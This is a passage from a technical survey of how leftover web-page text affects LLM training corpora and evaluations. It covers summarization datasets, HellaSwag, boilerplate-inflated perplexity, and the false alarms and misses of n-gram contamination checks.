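This suggests a way to estimate what is in an undisclosed training mix. Mansour and Heckel tried it on two models whose mixes are public, and the estimates were close for most sources, though the classifier misclassified some general Common Crawl text as C4. They also compared chat models' answers. On one set of prompts, their small classifier couldn't distinguish DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's, though a larger one could about 70% of the time. They suggest that DeepSeek may have trained on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts,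 but this is also an inference about undisclosed data.

### Perplexity across corpora

To see whether the differences affect a model's predictions, Mansour and Heckel trained seven 160-million-parameter models, each on 3.2 billion tokens from a different corpus, and an eighth on an equal mix of all seven. Each row below is one model, and each column is the text they tested it on. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

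| Trained on | C4 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | DolmaCC | RedPajama-V2 | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Mix | WikiText-103 | Paloma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 54.8 | 31.4 | 37.8 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| FineWeb | 34.2 | 34.4 | 38.9 | 32.9 | 29.5 | 53.1 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 28.9 | 45.4 | 29.5 | 34.1 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
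| DolmaCC | 35.4 | 40.8 | 49.8 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 48.0 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 61.8 |
| RedPajama-V2 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 | 26.7 | 54.3 | 29.2 | 36.8 | 49.0 | 55.0 |
| DCLM | 41.2 | 41.4 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 33.1 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 36.4 | 46.3 | 42.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 43.5 | 45.1 | 51.9 | 39.6 | 35.7 | 57.2 | 23.7 | 40.6 | 45.4 | 66.3 |
| Mix | 32.8 | 34.8 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 27.2 | 33.4 | 26.4 | 31.6 | 42.7 | 41.2 |

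On each of the seven corpora, the model trained on that corpus did best and the mixed model came second. The mixed model also did best on WikiText-103, a set of good Wikipedia articles, and on Paloma, a collection that includes code, Reddit posts and academic text. Mansour and Heckel conclude that combining corpora helps a model generalise.

The DCLM column suggests that the models learned formatting as well as content. Models trained on other corpora had perplexities between 45.4 and 57.2 on DCLM text, while the DCLM model had 32.3. The mixed model had 33.4, although only a seventh of its training text came from DCLM. A model could learn a habit such as extra line breaks from that much text, but it would be surprising if it also learned nearly everything else that distinguishes DCLM. Repeating the perplexity test with the formatting removed would show how much of the gap comes from the line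 breaks, but Mansour and Heckel didn't do this.

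## Can evaluations be trusted when tests contain the same leftovers?

Nearly all comparisons of cleaning methods so far depend on benchmark scores or perplexity. But researchers build many tests from web pages, so a test can contain leftover page text too. A model may then lose points for writing clean text, or gain points for learning a site's templates.

### Summaries taken from page markup

To test how well a model summarizes, researchers compare its output with a *reference summary* of the same article. Writing hundreds of thousands of these by hand would cost too much, so they look for text on news pages that already works as a summary.

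Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the XSum dataset from 226,711 BBC articles. A BBC article usually opens with a one-sentence introduction, which the HTML marks with the class name "story-body_introduction". They used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the text to summarize.

For *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million summaries from the pages of 38 publishers. The summaries are the descriptions that pages supply to search engines and social media in the HTML tags `og:description`, `twitter:description` and `description`. If a page had several different descriptions, they used the first in that order. Readers of the page don't see these descriptions, as Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019) point out in *What is this Article about?*, so a bad one can easily go unnoticed.

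Both methods work only if a site always uses the same tag for the same purpose. *Dataset for Automatic Summarization of Russian News* (2020) had to exclude every article one site published before June 2010 because the description tags didn't contain summaries. On the bridge story's page, publishing software might fill the tag with the first 100 characters of the article and three dots, or with a slogan for the whole newspaper. Grusky and colleagues removed summaries that copied too much of the article, which should catch many of the cut-off openings. A slogan would get through this filter because it shares almost no words with the article.

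In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) found such a slogan in Newsroom, where one reference summary begins "Get Washington DC, Virginia, Maryland and national news". They also studied CNN/Daily Mail, which uses the two sites' bullet-point highlights as summaries. After reading examples from both datasets, they wrote simple rules to count the flaws they had noticed, which included links to other articles, placeholder text and stray HTML.

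| Dataset | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.47% | 5.92% | 4.19% |
| Newsroom | 3.21% | 3.22% | 3.17% |

The figures are approximate because rules like these find only the kinds of flaws someone has already noticed. In CNN/Daily Mail, flawed summaries are about nine times as common in the test set as in the training set.

Summaries are usually scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with the reference. One CNN/Daily Mail reference has three sentences about the footballer Michael Carrick, totaling 30 words, followed by a ten-word link that begins "READ:". A model that wrote exactly those three sentences would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, giving an F1 of 0.86. A model that added the link would score 1. If every flawed test summary lowered a perfect model's score by this much, its average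 would fall by about 0.6 points out of 100, which is small but could change the order of two closely matched systems.

Some datasets were much worse. *SportsSum2.0* (2021) reports that more than 15% of the reference texts in an earlier set of Chinese sports reports contained noisy sentences, and 9.8% contained advertisements or irrelevant link text. Cleaning all 5,428 reports by hand took about 200 hours.

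### Author lines and missing facts

Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021), in *XL-Sum*, also used BBC articles, in 44 languages. For the summary, they looked for a bold paragraph near the top instead of using the first line, which in many articles contained the author's name or the date of the last update. Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, warn that XSum's summaries can contain author names and dates too. Neither group reports how often this happens.

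Leftover text can also get into the article that a model has to summarize. A page with a video may include a message for browsers that can't play it, and a program that copies the page's text could copy this message too. None of these audits reports how often that happened.

*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* (2022) directly tests the effect of noise in the article. Adding computer code to XSum articles lowered a small model's ROUGE score from 43.4 to 31.5, but it lowered a large model's score only from 48.9 to 47.5. Adding random sentences, which resemble teasers more than code does, lowered the large model's score to 42.7. These tests used a noise level of 0.5, probably far more than a real page would leave behind, so they don't show how much a stray caption matters.

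A more common flaw in XSum is that the summary contains facts missing from the article. In *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021) read 200 examples from each of three datasets. They classed 55% of the XSum examples as noisy, nearly all because the summary contained such facts. Only two XSum summaries were cut off or unrelated to the article. In CNN/Daily Mail, 18% of the summaries contained facts missing from the article, and none were cut off or unrelated. That last result is consistent with the 4.19% from the earlier audit, because a good summary with a link at the end wouldn't fall into either category.

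XSum's method of building examples probably causes many of the missing facts. It removes each article's opening sentence, which may be the only place a name or detail appears. In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe an article about a football transfer. The reference summary names the striker Brian Graham, but the remaining article contains neither "Brian" nor "striker". The summarization model BART wrote "midfielder Scott Graham" instead. In a sample of 43 such summaries, all gave the player's full name and 88% gave the position, so training had taught the model to include these details even when it had to guess.

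It is unclear whether XL-Sum's rule solved this problem. Hasan and colleagues had people check about 250 examples per dataset. They found information that couldn't be inferred from the article in 71.7% of XSum summaries and 37.4% of English XL-Sum summaries. But Guo and colleagues used three automatic measures of factual consistency and found no significant improvement from XSum to XL-Sum.

*A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024) reports that CNN/Daily Mail was still the most widely used summarization dataset, and it also lists XSum. It is less clear how many researchers still use Newsroom.

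### HellaSwag

HellaSwag matters more here because Penedo and colleagues used it to test C4's filtering rules for use in FineWeb, and it was the only benchmark Henriksson and colleagues used to test line filtering. About two-thirds of the 10,042 questions in its usual test set come from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and the rest come from descriptions of videos. Each question's correct ending is the original text, and an early GPT model wrote the three wrong ones.

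*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all these questions, and people checked a sample of its labels. The model found language errors in 30.9% of the prompts, 24.1% of the correct endings and 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. In 85.1% of the questions, the wrong endings contained something implausible in itself, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". In 8.0%, more than one answer was acceptable, and these groups overlap.

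When models had to choose an ending without the prompt, 68% of their choices stayed the same on average. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about three-fifths of its lead over guessing. Ten models all answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the prompt. Replacing the prompt with dummy Latin text gave similar results.

Most of these flaws come from the old model's writing, not from leftover page text. But HellaSwag also contains some leftover formatting, which EvalScope, a program for testing models, removes from the endings before scoring.

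The main concern for research on cleaning is that cleaner training data might raise a model's HellaSwag score by making it better at recognising well-formed text, without giving it any more common sense. Sensitivity to style could also be one reason why rewriting lowered HellaSwag scores in Huang and colleagues' experiment, since the correct endings are original text and their style may be less familiar to a model trained on rewritten pages. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them.

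Developers still use the benchmark. Chizhov and colleagues list the Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 reports among those that include it, and Inspect Evals' *HellaSwag* explains how to run it on newer models such as GPT-5 nano.

### How boilerplate lowers perplexity

Perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, so a model can get a better score on a text just because part of it is boilerplate. Suppose a model has an average loss of 3.0 nats per token on ordinary prose. Its perplexity is then $e^{3.0}$, or about 20. If 10% of the test tokens are familiar menus and notices with a loss of only 0.1, the perplexity becomes

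$$\exp(0.9\times 3.0+0.1\times 0.1)=e^{2.71}\approx 15.$$

The model predicts the prose no better than before. To reach a perplexity of 15 on prose alone, it would have to lower its loss by 0.29 nats per token. Doubling the length of training lowered the loss by only 0.12 in the small models that Guo, Peng and colleagues trained on clean C4 text.

With 2% boilerplate, the perplexity would be 19.0, and with 20% it would be 11.2. Other residue can raise the perplexity. If 1% of the tokens came from hash strings with a loss of 8, it would be 21.1. Bits per byte has the same weakness, because it also combines the loss on all the text.

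Leftover web page text in a test can reverse the ranking of two models. In the invented example below, one model was trained on pages with boilerplate and the other on clean pages. The second model is slightly better at prose, but its training data contained few cookie notices.

| Training text | Loss on prose | Loss on boilerplate | Perplexity on prose | Perplexity with 10% boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
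| With boilerplate | 3.05 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 15.7 |
| Clean | 3.00 | 2.0 | 20.1 | 18.2 |

The model that is worse at prose scores better on the mixed text, so a test set with leftover text can favour training data with the same leftovers.

The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the effect on real test sets is uncertain. Mansour and Heckel found that, among models trained on a single corpus, the model trained on a given corpus predicted that corpus best. The effect may explain part of this finding, but they reported one perplexity for each corpus without separating prose from boilerplate.

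### False alarms in contamination checks

The usual check for contamination looks for word sequences that a test question and a training document share:

1. A program often starts by converting both texts to lower case and removing punctuation.
2. It lists every run of $n$ words in the question. With $n=13$, a 40-word question has 28 runs.
3. It searches the training data for those runs and flags the question or the document if enough of them match.

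Templates can make a test question appear to be in the training data when it isn't. Suppose an exam question begins with a 15-word instruction: "Read the passage below and choose the answer that best completes the sentence that follows." If an unrelated exam page has the same instruction, the two texts share three overlapping runs of 13 words, even though the page doesn't contain the rest of the question.

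Stray markup can hide a real copy of a test question. Suppose a web page contains the whole question, but the text extractor left the line-break tag `<br>` after every tenth word. Removing punctuation turns each tag into the word "br", which breaks up every 13-word run from the question, so a check for 13-word matches misses the copy.

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to score a match. The table applies simplified versions of these methods to the two invented pages.

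| Scoring method | Instruction only | Full copy with stray tags |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared run of 13 words | flagged | missed |
| Share of the question's words in a shared run of 8 or more | 38% | 100% |
| Share of the question's 8-word runs that match | 24% | 36% |
| Longest shared run, as a share of the question | 38% | 25% |

In Singh and colleagues' tests, the longest match worked best overall, partly because it limits the effect of short templates scattered through a question. On these two pages, though, it ranks the false alarm above the real copy. Their version can skip a few mismatched tokens, but only where one token replaces another. This would probably not help here, because an inserted tag shifts all the words after it.

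Developers can reduce false alarms by excluding common text. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of common 13-word sequences that don't count as matches, including strings of "true" and "false" from multiple-choice answers. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes removing exam instructions, boilerplate and formatting from the list of sequences before the search.

The program behind *Olmo 3* gives rare sequences more weight than common ones. In the usual form of this weighting, a sequence that appears in $m$ of $N$ test questions has a weight of

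$$\log\frac{N}{m}.$$

In a set of 10,000 questions, an instruction that appears in 1,000 of them would have a weight of 2.3, while a sequence that appears in only one would have a weight of 9.2. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes using the same program with sequences of eight tokens instead of five, so a match requires a longer overlap.

### How often the checks are wrong

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report one of the few measured false-alarm rates. They searched for exact runs of 50 characters and flagged a question if at least 80% of its runs appeared in a corpus. A language model then compared the flagged questions with the matching documents. It judged 3.1% of the flagged questions to be false alarms in the Pile, 1% in DCLM's corpus and 3% in a Common Crawl snapshot from early 2025. The false alarms were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?",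 which also appeared in an unrelated list of sentences.

Many other matches contained the question but not its answer. These made up 18.1% of the flagged questions in the Pile, 10.9% in DCLM and 30.2% in the snapshot. They are real matches, but they probably help a model less than matches that include the answer.

A looser rule can flag far more harmless text. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) describes a test of how well models find code for a business software platform. In one part, 22.83% of the items shared a 13-word sequence with the training data or, if they were shorter than that, matched training text exactly. Only 2.08% matched in both the question and the code. All 46 questions that matched exactly had at most 12 words and were generic titles such as "Copy an array". The paper attributes the high rate largely to short templates and recurring code. Nobody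 checked every match by hand, so 22.83% is not itself an error rate. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes a similar rule that flags an item for a single shared sequence, and treats the resulting counts as upper limits.

Missed copies are harder to count because no complete list of the contaminated questions exists. Singh and colleagues estimated how much a model gained from the flagged questions by subtracting its score on the unflagged questions from its score on the whole benchmark. This gain should be large if a check flags the right questions. By this measure, checks missed many contaminated questions when they required more than eight matching tokens or ignored sequences that were rare in the training data. But shorter sequences also match more templates, which causes more false alarms.

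The estimated gain is useful but doesn't show which matches are real. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that loose settings flagged many questions in MATH and in SQuAD, a reading test, but found no gain from them. The flags may have been false alarms, or the model may have seen the text without benefiting from it. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so many sequences matched that the developers couldn't estimate the gain well.

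Results for HellaSwag differ widely with the method used. Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions and flagged none in any of four corpora. *Llama 2* (2023) flagged 848 of 10,042, or 8.4%, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), which also gives 8.3% from a separate check. The Llama 2 check allowed a few mismatched tokens, while Xu and colleagues required exact matches, including capital letters. The exact search could therefore have missed some copies because of HellaSwag's formatting residue. But the studies also used different data and thresholds, and no study has measured how many matches are missed because of stray markup.

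Contamination could also affect comparisons of cleaning methods. Xu and colleagues flagged 32.6% of their ARC-Challenge questions and 27.7% of their MMLU questions in DCLM's corpus. If one extractor or filter keeps more quiz pages than another, a model trained on its output may score higher on these tests for that reason alone. Xu and colleagues trained no models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

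### What the scores fail to detect

An extractor's accuracy score is a poor guide to how well a model trained on its text will perform. jusText scored well below trafilatura on all three extraction benchmarks compared earlier, but in Gowtham and colleagues' test, a model trained on jusText's output did slightly better than one trained on trafilatura's. Dripper scored far above trafilatura on WebMainBench, but when Ma and colleagues trained models on the output of each, the model trained on Dripper's scored only about one point higher.

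One likely reason is that later filters remove some of the differences between the extractors' outputs. These comparisons involve only a few extractors, and some of the differences in training results are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The comparisons show that a much more accurate extractor can bring little benefit in training, but accuracy may still matter in other cases.

General benchmarks can also miss serious damage, as they did when extractors lost tables in Li and colleagues' experiments. Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model adds leftovers to its own writing. If a model ended every news summary with a "READ:" link, its HellaSwag score wouldn't drop, and it could score higher on a few CNN/Daily Mail articles.
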